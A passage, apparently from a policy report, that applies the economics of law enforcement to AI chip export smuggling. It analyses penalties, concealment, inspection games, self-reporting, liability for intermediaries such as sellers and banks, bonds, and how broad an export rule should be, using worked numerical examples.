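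Stigler also noticed that when each additional crime raises the chance of being caught, offenders have a reason to commit a few very large crimes instead of many small ones. If every order had an independent 10 percent chance of detection regardless of size, a buyer would face a 10 percent risk with one order for 1,000 servers and a 65 percent risk with ten orders of 100. Sellers and licensing officers can remove this advantage by checking large orders more closely. One company's controls did stop the alleged 750-server order, but a single case is little evidence of how many large orders get through.

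American prison terms for export offences depend little on volume. In the November 2024 manual, the federal sentencing guideline for these offences sets a starting level of 26 if the offence evaded national-security controls and 14 otherwise. For a first offender with no adjustments, level 26 means 63 to 78 months and level 14 means 15 to 21 months. Neither level depends on the value of the goods, so a conviction over one server starts at the same level as a conviction over a thousand. The fraud guideline in the same manual, by contrast, adds up to 30 levels as the loss grows.

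Judges have some room to make up the difference, because the guidelines are advisory and the commentary on export offences listed the volume of commerce as a factor judges may consider. Prosecutors can also charge several shipments as separate violations, which raises the maximum total sentence above 20 years. But a smuggler can't know in advance how a judge will use that discretion. It is also arguable whether level 26 or level 14 applies, because BIS formally lists "regional stability", not "national security", as its reason for controlling these chips.

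### Concealment and proof

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added concealment to the basic model by letting offenders pay to reduce their chance of being caught. He found that the highest possible fine is then not always the best one.

Suppose a smuggler who spends x million dollars on concealment faces a detection probability of 25 percent divided by (1 + x). With a $36 million fine, the smuggler minimizes the total expected cost by spending $2 million, which cuts the detection probability to 8.3 percent. The expected fine is then $3 million and the total expected cost is $5 million. If the fine rises to $144 million, the smuggler spends $5 million, the detection probability falls to 4.2 percent and the total expected cost is $11 million. Quadrupling the fine only slightly more than doubles the expected cost of smuggling, and the authorities detect half as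 large a share of the violations that still occur.

In this model a higher fine never makes smuggling cheaper overall, since smugglers could have bought the same concealment before the increase. But it can do harm by leading them to spend more on concealment. That spending produces nothing useful, and when it lowers the detection probability p, agents seize fewer servers and learn less about the trade.

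Governments often respond by punishing the cover-up as well. Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that this only moves the problem up a level, because a penalty for lying gives liars a reason to hide the lie better. For the threat to work at every level, the cover-up would need a heavier penalty than the crime, the cover-up of the cover-up a heavier one still, and so on. He notes that the federal sentencing guidelines tend to punish the cover-up less than the crime. Obstruction of justice starts at offense level 14, even after an increase in 2003, while evading national-security export controls starts at 26.

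A smuggler convicted of the export offence who also obstructed the investigation normally gets two additional offence levels, which raises the sentencing range from 63–78 months to 78–97. A smuggler who cares only about sentence length therefore does better by lying if the lie has more than about a one-in-five chance of ending the investigation. The increase is a weak deterrent against deceiving inspectors, which defendants in the case involving the American server maker Supermicro allegedly did with staged servers.

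Sanchirico would rather make concealment less productive, so that each dollar spent on it buys violators less protection. His example is conspirators who secretly keep documents the group agreed to destroy, in case they later want to trade them to prosecutors. Simply making concealment harder may backfire if violators respond by putting more effort into it.

*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the maximum fine is best when inspections are unannounced, but a lower fine may be best when they are announced. Notice gives a violator time to hide the violation, and a heavy fine makes hiding it worthwhile. BIS can't easily carry out surprise inspections in countries where it needs the government's cooperation to visit.

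Uniform penalties also encourage people to choose the violations that are hardest to detect. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that many taxpayers choose evasion strategies on this basis, since the chance of detection varies greatly between items on a tax return. Chip smugglers who face the same fine on every route likewise have a reason to prefer the country with the fewest inspectors. A larger fine for diversion through poorly policed places would offset this incentive, at least for firms that can pay it.

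Harsher penalties may also make courts more reluctant to convict. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that when guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so imposing the maximum penalty for every offense may encourage crime. For example, if doubling a $50 million penalty cuts the chance of conviction from 80 to 35 percent, the expected penalty for a defendant on trial falls from $40 million to $35 million. This concern applies to criminal export cases, where jurors must decide whether a seller knew where the servers were going. It is much weaker for BIS's civil penalties, which require neither a jury nor proof of knowledge.

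### The inspection game

All these models assume that inspectors follow a policy fixed in advance. Tsebelis, in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, but a speeding driver faces police who also think about what drivers will do. Tsebelis argued that when police respond to drivers, a heavier penalty changes how often they patrol but not how much drivers speed.

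In a simple example, each dealer gains $1 million by smuggling and pays a $4 million fine if an agency inspects. The agency spends $20,000 on each inspection and values each violation it finds at $200,000. Dealers are indifferent between smuggling and complying when the chance of inspection is 25 percent. The agency is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the share of dealers who smuggle is 20,000 / 200,000, or 10 percent. The only equilibrium is at these two rates. If fewer than 10 percent smuggled, inspections would cost more than they were worth, the agency would stop, and dealers would go back to smuggling.

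Doubling the fine to $8 million lowers the inspection rate that keeps dealers indifferent to 12.5 percent, but the share who smuggle stays at 10 percent because the fine doesn't enter the agency's calculation. Cutting the cost of each inspection to $10,000 lowers that share to 5 percent.

In 1990, the journal that had published the argument carried an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis. Bianco objected that a one-off game is the wrong model because police and public meet repeatedly. Ordeshook thought two-person games were too simple for the question and found technical errors. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered with two further models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more strategies, and reached the same result in both.

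The effect of a higher fine depends on whether the agency can commit to an inspection rate. If it can, dealers face a fixed probability of detection, and the higher fine deters them as in Becker's model. BIS is partly committed, because Congress sets its staff for the year and an officer posted abroad will carry out checks whatever the fine for smuggling is. But its officers also police firearms and aircraft parts, so BIS could reassign them if harsher penalties convinced it that chip smuggling had become rare.

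Laboratory evidence supports half of the prediction. In a 2009 experiment by the sociologist Heiko Rauhut, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, participants could steal money from one another and inspectors could pay to check on them. Under heavier punishment the inspectors checked less, as Tsebelis predicted, but the participants also stole less, as Becker would have expected. Real players may not reach the equilibrium. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of game between an AI model that answers questions and another that audits the answers, and notes that players who adjust gradually need not settle at the equilibrium.

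A related problem arises when an inspector's rewards depend on the number of violators caught. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, point out that a low count can mean strict monitoring and few violators, or lax monitoring that catches only a few of many. An outsider can't tell which, so an inspector who cares only about pay will monitor laxly.

Suppose that potential violators' gains are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, and that an inspector wants to maximize the number of violators caught. With a $5 million penalty, the inspector does this by catching every violator, which deters half of the potential violators. With a $10 million penalty, the number caught is highest when the inspector catches only half of the violators. The expected penalty is $5 million in both cases, so the crime rate is the same. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that with other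 distributions of gains, the harsher penalty can leave more crime than the milder one. The result reverses for inspectors who care strongly about preventing crime. BIS doesn't pay its agents by the case, but it defends its budget with totals of convictions and fines, which have the same ambiguity.

### Rewarding violators who come forward

The state can also get information from the violators themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a scheme in which anyone who admits a violation pays a reduced fine with certainty, and anyone who stays silent faces the full fine with probability p. If the reduced fine equals p times the full one, violators report and deterrence is unchanged, because the average fine for a violation is the same as before. The state saves money because it no longer has to investigate those who confess. Threatening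 silent violators with prison strengthens the scheme, and if courts make no mistakes, nobody serves the sentence, because every violator prefers to report.

Early reports also let the authorities limit the harm, as Polinsky and Shavell note of a toxic leak. This could be the largest benefit in the chip trade. If a seller reports a suspicious buyer while the servers are still in a transit country, agents may be able to stop them, whereas a conviction three years later does not recover them.

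BIS has a scheme of this kind, whose terms it revised in September 2024. The starting point for a civil fine is up to the value of the transaction in ordinary cases and up to the statutory maximum in egregious ones. Disclosure halves it in both. To qualify, a company must come forward before the government has learned of the same facts elsewhere and begun an inquiry. Deliberately failing to disclose a significant violation counts against the company if BIS finds out. The discount applies to civil fines, and the Justice Department decides separately whether to prosecute.

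Half is a small discount by the theory's standard. For the firm that bought 100 servers for $55 million, disclosure in an egregious case would cut the maximum fine from $110 million to $55 million. A firm that cared only about the money would disclose only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 50 percent. If it put the chance at 10 percent, the discount would have to exceed 90 percent. In practice, BIS has long closed most disclosures with a warning letter or no action, so the discount for an honest mistake is much larger than half. A firm that smuggled on purpose can't count on such treatment, and disclosure would also give prosecutors evidence against it.

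The scheme therefore mostly attracts established exporters. Their auditors or employees might expose a violation, and they risk losing their licences if they stay silent and are caught. They also find violations they never intended, such as a distributor reselling to a forbidden buyer.

The owner of a shell company has almost nothing to gain by disclosing a violation. With $1 million in the company and p at 25 percent, the expected loss from silence is $250,000, so BIS would have to settle for less than that on a violation that made a $45 million profit. The owner would also have to reveal who was behind the company and give up the next deal.

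Helpers in the United States are better candidates. A helper who faces a 25 percent chance of prison, and would pay $8 million to avoid a certain prison term, should accept any bargain they consider less bad than losing $2 million, perhaps a guilty plea with probation. Only prosecutors can offer that bargain, since BIS can settle only civil liability. It is worth more to the government than a company's report of its own mistake, because a helper can name the people abroad who will never disclose anything.

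## Theory: penalties on intermediaries

Organisers abroad whom no American court can reach still need intermediaries, which are the sellers, distributors, freight forwarders, banks and data centres whose services make evasion possible. Many intermediaries have assets, customers and a fixed address in a country where BIS can act. A penalty on an intermediary for the organiser's breach is called a collateral sanction.

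The case for penalizing intermediaries depends on whether the violator can pay. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform, such as an online marketplace, that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do, there is no need to make the platform liable. If they can't, making the platform pay the rest gives it a reason to charge more and to look for harmful firms and block them. Penalizing a chip seller likewise adds little when the buyer is a large solvent company, but could add a lot when the buyer is a shell company.

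### Who should answer for the violator

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalize people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang sums up his answer as the conditions of efficacy, cost and incentive. A good gatekeeper can spot or stop misconduct before the authorities can, does so at lower cost, and already has some reason to do it, such as a reputation to protect.

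The last condition is a matter of degree, because a seller with a strong enough reason of its own to refuse would need no penalty. The effectiveness of a penalty depends partly on the evader's alternatives, since one seller's refusal does not prevent the purchase if another seller will take the order.

Holding a solvent partner liable for a firm that can't pay may also backfire. In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (1995) studied American environmental law, under which courts had begun to make banks pay for their borrowers' pollution. He showed that lender liability can make accidents more frequent, because the lender passes its expected costs on to the firm through the terms of the loan, and a firm that owes more has less to lose.

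In a numerical example from *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008), an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 with it. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. Taking care costs the entrepreneur the equivalent of $18 and cuts the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 percent.

If the lender has first claim on the licence and no liability, it can lend without interest. The owner then stands to lose $200 in an accident, so care is worth $20 to the owner, who takes it. If the lender has to pay whatever the victim can't collect from the owner, it must ask for $389 back even from a careful owner. The owner then has only $111 to lose, so care is worth about $11 and the owner stops taking it. A lender who foresees this has to ask for $500, the full value of the business.

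Pitchford concluded that partial liability for the lender, or an equivalent rule on how much of their own money owners must invest, works best. Boyer and Laffont (1994), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, found that the best level of liability depends on what the bank can observe. Full liability works if the bank knows everything about the firm, but if the firm can hide its profits, a fully liable bank lends too little. If the firm can hide how careful it is, a fully liable bank abandons too many projects and still gets too little care. Partial liability does better, though for some projects the share needed to induce care is so large that the bank won't lend.

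Others found the perverse effect less general than it first seemed. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) credits Balkenborg, and Lewis and Sappington, with showing that more liability can help when the lender has most of the bargaining power or when accidents vary in more complex ways. Pitchford (2001), in a reply with the same title as his original paper, agreed that the lender's deep pockets and bargaining power weaken the effect.

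Hiriart and Martimort find that if a regulator can control the contract between a risky firm and the partner who hired it, being able to seize more of the partner's wealth adds nothing. If the regulator cannot control the contract, making the partner liable can achieve much of what control would, provided the partner has enough wealth that can be seized. Regulators cannot control the hidden contracts between shell companies and the buyers behind them, so the theory supports penalizing the buyers. But an American court can seize little from a laboratory in China.

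Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, concludes that a regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should put the whole fine on whoever hired a firm that may be unable to pay, unless the hired firm has most of the bargaining power. If both partners may be unable to pay, the regulator should split the fine almost equally, because otherwise they will arrange for the profit to go to whichever of them the regulator targets less. Two small distributors could likewise shift a smuggling profit to one of them if BIS pursued only the other.

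Pitchford's mechanism applies only partly to chip smuggling. Taxi accidents result from carelessness, but smugglers divert servers on purpose, and a higher price for servers at least reduces their gain. The perverse effect is a bigger worry for small resellers who mean to comply. If their banks or suppliers were liable for their violations and charged them more as a result, the resellers would have less to lose and less reason to check their customers.

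### The seller's calculation

In the example of the 100 B300 servers, suppose the seller earns a 10 percent margin on the $55 million sale, or $5.5 million. With p at 25 percent and a maximum civil fine of $110 million, the seller faces an expected fine of $27.5 million if the buyer diverts the servers.

Under strict liability, the seller owes the fine however careful it was. Let q be the chance that this buyer will divert. The seller refuses the order when

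q × $27.5 million > $5.5 million

so its cutoff is a 20 percent chance of diversion. More generally the cutoff is m / (2p), where m is the seller's margin as a share of the price. The table gives the cutoff for different margins and detection probabilities.

| Seller's margin | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
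| 70% | Never refuses | Never refuses | Never refuses | 70% |

The fine is a multiple of the price, not the profit, so it deters sellers with the highest margins least. If p is 5 percent, a seller with a 10 percent margin breaks even on a sale to a buyer who is certain to smuggle.

The seller's caution therefore depends on both the probability of detection and the size of penalties. Huang points out that when a state raises the penalty for wrongdoers and cuts detection to match, they face the same expected penalty but gatekeepers become less careful. If BIS halved the detection probability p to 12.5 percent and Congress doubled the fine for smugglers only, the seller's cutoff would rise from 20 to 40 percent.

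At a 25 percent detection rate, strict liability would shut out many honest buyers. Among buyers with a 25 percent chance of diverting, the seller would turn away three honest firms for each smuggler. The seller can do better by checking buyers. If a site visit and a review of the buyer's accounts cost $100,000, expose 80 percent of smugglers and wrongly rule out 5 percent of honest buyers, the seller will check any buyer whose chance of diverting is between about 2 and 53 percent, and refuse outright only buyers above that range.

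A seller can also raise its price. An increase of about 3 percent would offset the risk from a buyer with a 25 percent chance of diverting. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani 2003) warns that such increases may drive out only law-abiding clients. An extra $1.6 million will hardly deter a smuggler who expects to make $45 million, but it may drive away a start-up on a tight budget, which leaves a riskier pool of buyers. Hamdani also expects liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients, so its effect depends largely on how well they can tell honest buyers from smugglers.

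A fine alone may not deter a seller who knowingly sells to a smuggler for a share of the profit. A side payment of $22 million would cover the seller's expected fine and still leave the smuggler $23 million. The seller and smuggler together lose money only if the detection probability p is above about 46 percent, so at lower detection rates the main deterrent is the threat of prison for the people at the selling company who agreed to the deal.

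Under a negligence rule, the seller pays only if it skipped checks that a careful seller would have made. If the $100,000 check is the standard, the seller makes it and serves every buyer who passes, including 95 percent of the honest ones. But BIS or a court has to decide what counts as careful, and sellers may then spend money on paperwork rather than on finding smugglers. Huang cites the legal scholar Frank Partnoy's complaint that gatekeepers invest too much in meeting the requirements of such defences. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) adds that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. An auditor paid by the chip buyer would have the same conflict.

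Under a knowledge standard, the seller is liable only for diversions it knew about, so it does better by not checking its buyers. A seller that doesn't check earns $5.5 million from every buyer and faces no penalty. Checking a buyer with a 25 percent chance of diverting would cost it about $1.4 million on average, mostly in sales it would have to refuse.

Strict liability can also discourage a seller from investigating after the servers have shipped. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman pointed out in 1997 that a company that investigates its own conduct makes the government more likely to learn of a violation. If a customer had diverted 100 servers last year, and an audit of that year's customers raised the probability of detection from 25 to 40 percent, the seller's expected fine would rise from $27.5 million to $44 million. Arlen and Kraakman favoured lower penalties for firms that monitor,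 report and cooperate, which is the principle behind BIS's discount for disclosure.

### "High probability" and red flags

American export law mixes these standards. BIS need not prove knowledge to fine a company that exports chips without a required licence, but when a customer diverts servers after a lawful sale, the seller's liability usually depends on "knowledge". In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025), the export lawyer Michael Huneke explains that the term includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as actual knowledge. He describes the July 2025 settlement with Cadence as the first significant corporate case to rest on this wider definition.

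The regulations also allow officials to infer knowledge from wilful avoidance of the facts, which reduces the reward for ignorance but does not remove it. A seller who puts the chance of diversion at 40 percent would refuse the order under strict liability, because the expected fine is $11 million, twice the profit. But 40 percent may not be the "high probability" needed to show knowledge, and a seller who never asks has no estimate.

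BIS partly closes this gap by publishing red flags, which are warning signs that a company should resolve before it proceeds. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarizes the May 2025 guidance and what recent cases add to it. The signs include a customer with no history in the business, a data centre without the power or cooling for the order, and payment from a company that does not appear in the shipping papers. A seller that ignores such signs makes it easier for BIS to prove awareness of a high probability.

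Red flags bring the knowledge standard closer to negligence, but mainly for facts that reach the seller. Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter who sees no red flags may normally accept what the customer says. Domestic US sales are a particular weak point, because they need no export licence and the seller has less reason to ask where the servers will go.

People disagree about how strict the law should be with sellers who ignore signs of smuggling. The Senate staff who wanted "knowing" charges in 2024 have support from some think tanks. In FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), Jack Burnham calls the indictment of three people connected to Supermicro evidence of "a clear failure of industry self-policing" and asks Congress for stronger due-diligence laws. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. Nvidia had earlier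 dismissed smuggling allegations as "tall tales".

How strongly a warning sign points to smuggling depends on how common it is among honest buyers. Suppose 5 percent of buyers are smugglers, and a red flag appears in 80 percent of smugglers' orders and 10 percent of honest ones. A buyer with that flag has about a 30 percent chance of being a smuggler. That is enough for a strictly liable seller to refuse the order, but it is hardly a high probability. A second, independent flag with the same rates raises the chance to 77 percent. The argument for bringing charges against sellers is therefore much stronger when they ignored several unrelated warnings than when they overlooked one.

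### From the chip designer to the data centre

Intermediaries differ in what they can observe, what they can pay and how easily an evader can replace them. A chip designer such as Nvidia is the hardest to replace, because few companies design such chips, and it could pay any fine in these examples. But it seldom sells to the final buyer, so it learns about diversion mainly from its server makers and from requests for support. If its margin is above 50 percent and the chance of detection is 25 percent, a fine of twice the price would not make it refuse a buyer it knew was a smuggler, because the expected fine is only half the price.

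Server makers know more, because they see who placed the order, where it went and whether anyone asked for help installing it. The large ones are solvent, and an evader who wants hundreds of servers quickly has few other suppliers. This makes them the best candidates for strict liability, or for a demanding negligence rule. However, people inside a company may have different interests from the company itself. One of the three defendants in the Supermicro case is a co-founder of the firm, and checks by compliance staff are less effective if senior managers are working around them.

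A distributor is even closer to the buyer and could visit its offices. But many distributors are small, and evaders can try another if one refuses. A distributor with $5 million in assets faces an expected loss of at most $1.25 million at 25 percent detection, far less than the $5.5 million profit, so it would sell even to a buyer it knew was a smuggler. The expected fine can exceed the profit only if the distributor has more than $22 million in assets that a fine can reach. The economist Tirole has analysed this problem, in which the party meant to cover an insolvent firm's liabilities may be insolvent too. BIS could address it by making server makers liable for their distributors' violations, which would give them a reason to choose solvent distributors.

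Freight forwarders see a shipment's weight, route and named recipient, but rarely its contents, which smugglers may describe falsely. There are many forwarders, and some have few assets. Suppose one earns $50,000 for moving the 100 servers. Strict liability for a $110 million fine would make it refuse any shipment with more than a 0.2 percent chance of diversion, which could rule out most chip shipments to transit countries. Forwarders with too few assets to pay the fine would take the work. It would be better to penalize forwarders for knowing participation and require them to report anything unusual.

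Banks have plenty of money but are in a similar position, because the fee for a $55 million transfer is tiny compared with the possible fine. A bank sees who is paying, how old the company is and whether the payer matches the customer, but it doesn't see the goods. Morrison Foerster advises banks to watch for new companies that begin making large cross-border payments soon after a rule changes. An evader can change banks, but dollar payments generally pass through American ones. This strengthens secondary sanctions, the penalties a state threatens against foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party. Heavy penalties can also make banks drop whole groups of customers. Huang cites banks that left Caribbean countries to avoid the risk of serving money launderers.

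A data centre's operator supplies the space and power, so it knows whether servers have arrived, and it can't move its building. If the shipping papers name a real data centre, asking its operator may settle whether the servers are there. Operators can also see who uses the machines remotely. The US licensing policy of January 2026, which allows case-by-case approval of some chips for China, adds licence conditions that restrict remote access by forbidden users. But a smuggler who doesn't plan to install the servers in the transit country needs only a plausible name and address there, and the US can't easily penalise the Chinese data centre that ends up with the servers.

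When several intermediaries work on one sale, each may rely on the others to check. The law-review article *Multiple Gatekeepers* treats such firms like people who jointly cause an accident. If three firms split one $110 million fine equally, the seller's expected fine would fall to about $9.2 million and its cutoff would rise from 20 to 60 percent. Fining each firm the full amount would avoid this, but it would also scare off more forwarders and banks.

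The duty to refuse and the duty to report have different effects. If a seller only refuses a suspicious buyer, the buyer may go to a less careful competitor. This is an example of displacement, in which violators move to another route or method when one is policed more closely. If the seller also tells BIS, the buyer's next attempt is more likely to fail. Banks already have to report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury.

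### Minimum assets, insurance and bonds

The state can also require buyers to hold a minimum amount of assets, so that they have something to lose if they are penalized. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because a minimum shuts out some honest firms along with shell companies.

An asset test at the time of purchase is also easy to evade if the owner can move or mortgage the assets afterwards. Che and Spier describe New York taxi owners who borrowed so heavily against their licences that accident victims found little left to seize. If a buyer of 100 servers had to own assets equal to the maximum fine of $110 million, the rule would stop most shell companies and most start-ups, but a rich smuggler could pass the test and move the assets the next day.

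Compulsory insurance lets people with few assets take part in a risky activity if they pay for the risk. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm, so their expected liability is only $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000. If the insurer can observe how careful they are and sets the premium accordingly, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 instead of $100. If the insurer can't observe care, insurance makes people less careful, because the policy pays for the harm and the premium leaves them with less to lose.

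Insurance might suit chip sellers who worry about honest mistakes, but it is unsuitable for buyers who may divert chips on purpose, because a policy that paid their fines would remove the deterrent.

A bond avoids this problem. The buyer deposits money that it forfeits if the servers leave the permitted site, or pays a surety company to guarantee that sum. If the surety has to pay, it recovers its loss from the buyer, so it has a reason to investigate buyers and refuse shell companies that could not repay it. US customs already requires bonds from many importers to cover unpaid duties.

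The bond needed to deter diversion depends on the chance of detecting it. If 25 percent of diversions are detected, the bond would have to match the $180 million fine needed to deter the buyer of 100 servers, which is more than three times the price of the servers. BIS could instead return the bond only to buyers who prove that the servers are still in place. If this exposed nine in ten diversions, a $50 million bond would be enough.

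An honest buyer would get the bond back but couldn't use the money in the meantime. At a capital cost of 8 percent a year, the $50 million bond would cost $4 million a year, or about 7 percent of the price of the servers. The bond could shrink as the servers aged and lost resale value. But at the asking prices of December 2026, the gain on 100 servers was $245 million, so the bond would have to be about $272 million, which few honest buyers could provide.

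### Lawful trade, small buyers and weaker sellers

Any rule that makes sellers more cautious also prevents some lawful sales. If a seller refuses five buyers who each have a 20 percent chance of diverting, it stops one diversion and loses four lawful sales on average. Those four sales would have earned it $22 million, and the buyers would have gained too. The refusals are worthwhile only if the harm from diverting 100 servers exceeds the combined gains from the lost sales. Sellers don't make this comparison, because they count their own profit and ignore the buyers' gains.

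Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, accept that liability can discourage useful business but deny that this justifies immunity for online platforms. They think this risk should guide the choice between strict and fault-based liability, and the size of damages. For chips, this could mean a negligence rule with a published list of checks where most buyers are honest, and strict liability on routes where diversion is common.

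Small buyers would bear more than their share under any of these rules, because checks have a fixed cost. A $100,000 check is 0.2 percent of the price of 100 servers and 18 percent of the price of one. A seller with a 10 percent margin earns $55,000 on a single server, which is less than the cost of the check, so it would refuse such orders or charge the buyer for the check. An exemption for small orders would help honest laboratories, but smugglers could use it by splitting up their purchases.

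Liability could also shift sales to sellers with weaker compliance and little to lose. Some evidence from other industries suggests that it does. Che and Spier cite a 1990 paper in which Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20 percent increase in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies outsourcing risky activities.

According to *Liability and organizational choice* (2002), oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 led to heavier liability. Nearly insolvent contractors take too little care, and their accidents can cost the company that hired them more than it saves by contracting out. This suggests that large server makers would drop risky distributors if they were liable for violations by the distributors' customers. If only the final seller were liable, server makers could leave the riskiest orders to distributors with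 almost no assets to seize.

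## Theory: the breadth of the rule

Congress sets BIS's budget and the maximum fines for export violations, but BIS decides how many goods, buyers, countries and uses a chip rule covers. It has changed that coverage every year since 2022. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* concludes that when the law fixes the penalties, the choice of standard can partly substitute for the fine. Economists disagree about whether an agency that catches few violators should demand less or cover more.

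### How a stricter rule can achieve less

W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1979 for less strict standards. A stricter standard makes the firms that comply do more, but it also raises the cost of complying, so some firms stop. If the agency catches few of the firms that stop, the loss can exceed the gain.

Suppose s measures how much checking the law requires of chip sellers, from 0 for none to 1 for a full investigation of every buyer. Meeting the standard costs a seller k × s², where k is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across sellers. A seller who breaks the rule does no checking at all and faces an expected penalty of 0.4, in the same units as the cost. Sellers comply when k × s² is no more than 0.4, so the share who comply is 0.4 / s², capped at 1. Total compliance is s times that share.

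| Standard (s) | Share of sellers who comply | Total compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.63 | 100% | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 63% | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 40% | 0.40 |

Total compliance is highest when s is 0.63, the strictest standard that every seller still meets. A law that required a full investigation of every buyer would produce less checking than one that required half as much. The best standard in this example is the square root of the expected penalty, so halving the detection probability would lower the best s to 0.45.

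Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, replied that this advice depends on the shape of the penalty. Viscusi and Zeckhauser assumed a lump sum, the same for a firm that falls slightly short as for one that does nothing. Suppose instead that the expected penalty is 0.4 times the shortfall. Each seller then checks until further checking would cost more than the penalty it saves, so its level of checking is 0.2 / k, or s if that is lower. When s rises from 0.63 to 1, total compliance rises from 0.43 to 0.52, because sellers who already fell short check as much as before and the others check more.

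A lump-sum penalty produces more compliance than a proportional one under a modest standard, but less under a strict standard. Jones found that American agencies' penalty policies vary with the violation, which weakens the general case for restraint. Export law mixes the two kinds of penalty. The maximum fine for a diverted shipment is the same whether the seller made ten checks or none, but BIS's guidelines give some credit for a good compliance programme. For a reseller with few assets, any fine larger than those assets is in effect a lump sum, so the argument for a modest standard is strongest for small firms that intend to comply.

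A ban that many people ignore can be worse than no ban. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, cites an estimate by Sigman that banning the legal disposal of used oil and requiring recycling instead would greatly increase illegal dumping, which is more hazardous than legal disposal. Similarly, if a government banned the weaker chips that Chinese customers now buy lawfully, some of those customers would turn to smugglers. The smugglers would have to hide their shipments whichever chips they carried, so they might bring the most powerful ones.

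Incomplete compliance isn't always a loss. Firms violate a rule when complying costs them more than the expected penalty, and *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* points out that a well-designed enforcement policy could use this to excuse firms for which compliance isn't worth its cost. It warns that agencies care more about the benefits of compliance than about its costs and will enforce too much, which gives legislators a reason to limit their budgets. That reasoning is hard to apply to chip smuggling. Complying costs dealers the most profit when their forbidden buyers pay the most, and those may well be the buyers the rule most needs to stop.

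### Spreading inspectors over more shipments

Most early models of incomplete enforcement treated the penalty as independent of the regulator's actions, as Garvie and Keeler (1994) noted. In practice, a broader rule also changes how often an agency can check each transaction.

Suppose that BIS can make 200 thorough checks a year on shipments of AI servers, and that each check would expose any diversion. If the rule covers 1,000 shipments, the detection probability is 20 percent. If BIS extends the rule to another 3,000 shipments without hiring anyone, the probability falls to 5 percent. At late-2025 prices, a solvent firm broke even on diversion at a detection probability of about 9 percent, so only the narrower rule would have deterred it.

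This assumes that BIS spreads its checks evenly. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) shows that enforcers often shouldn't. In its example, taxpayers gain $100 from a false deduction and the penalty is $1,000. If auditors can check 6 percent of returns, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If they announce that they will audit 12 percent of people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half is $120 and none of them cheats, while the other half cheats as before.

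For chips, suppose that smugglers' gains are spread evenly between $5 million and $15 million per shipment, that the fine is $100 million, and that each diversion does $40 million of harm. A 6 percent chance of detection on every shipment deters only smugglers who would gain less than $6 million, or 10 percent of them. The first 5 percentage points deter nobody, and deterrence per check is highest at 15 percent, which deters everyone. BIS should therefore raise the rate to 15 percent for 40 percent of shipments and check none of the rest. That deters 40 percent of smugglers with the same number of checks.

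Lando and Shavell prove this in general. If an agency has too few inspectors to apply the most productive rate everywhere, it should apply that rate to as many people as it can and not check the rest. With more inspectors, it may still be best to use different rates, but never more than two. However, if many potential violators would stop for a very small expected penalty, the first few checks deter many of them, and an even spread may be better. Focusing also has no advantage if the state can buy more enforcement at a constant cost, because a rate worth paying for in one group is worth paying for in all of them. BIS has to work within the budget Congress gives it, so focusing can help.

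Two other conditions are harder for BIS to meet. Violators must know where the agency is looking, since smugglers who don't know which routes it favours will treat the risk as the same everywhere. BIS can announce a route without announcing the date of each visit. Violators must also be unable to avoid the checks by changing what they do, and a smuggler can choose another transit country more easily than a taxpayer can change the first letter of a surname. A broad rule with focused checks therefore works best if BIS chooses what to check by something that is hard to change, such as the data centre where the servers are supposed to be.

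Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, add that stricter laws need costlier enforcement, so the best standard depends on a government's tax revenue and the honesty of its officials. BIS rules cover shipments that pass through many countries, and BIS often needs local cooperation to check those shipments. A uniform worldwide standard may be enforceable in one transit country but largely ignored in another.

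### Honest mistakes

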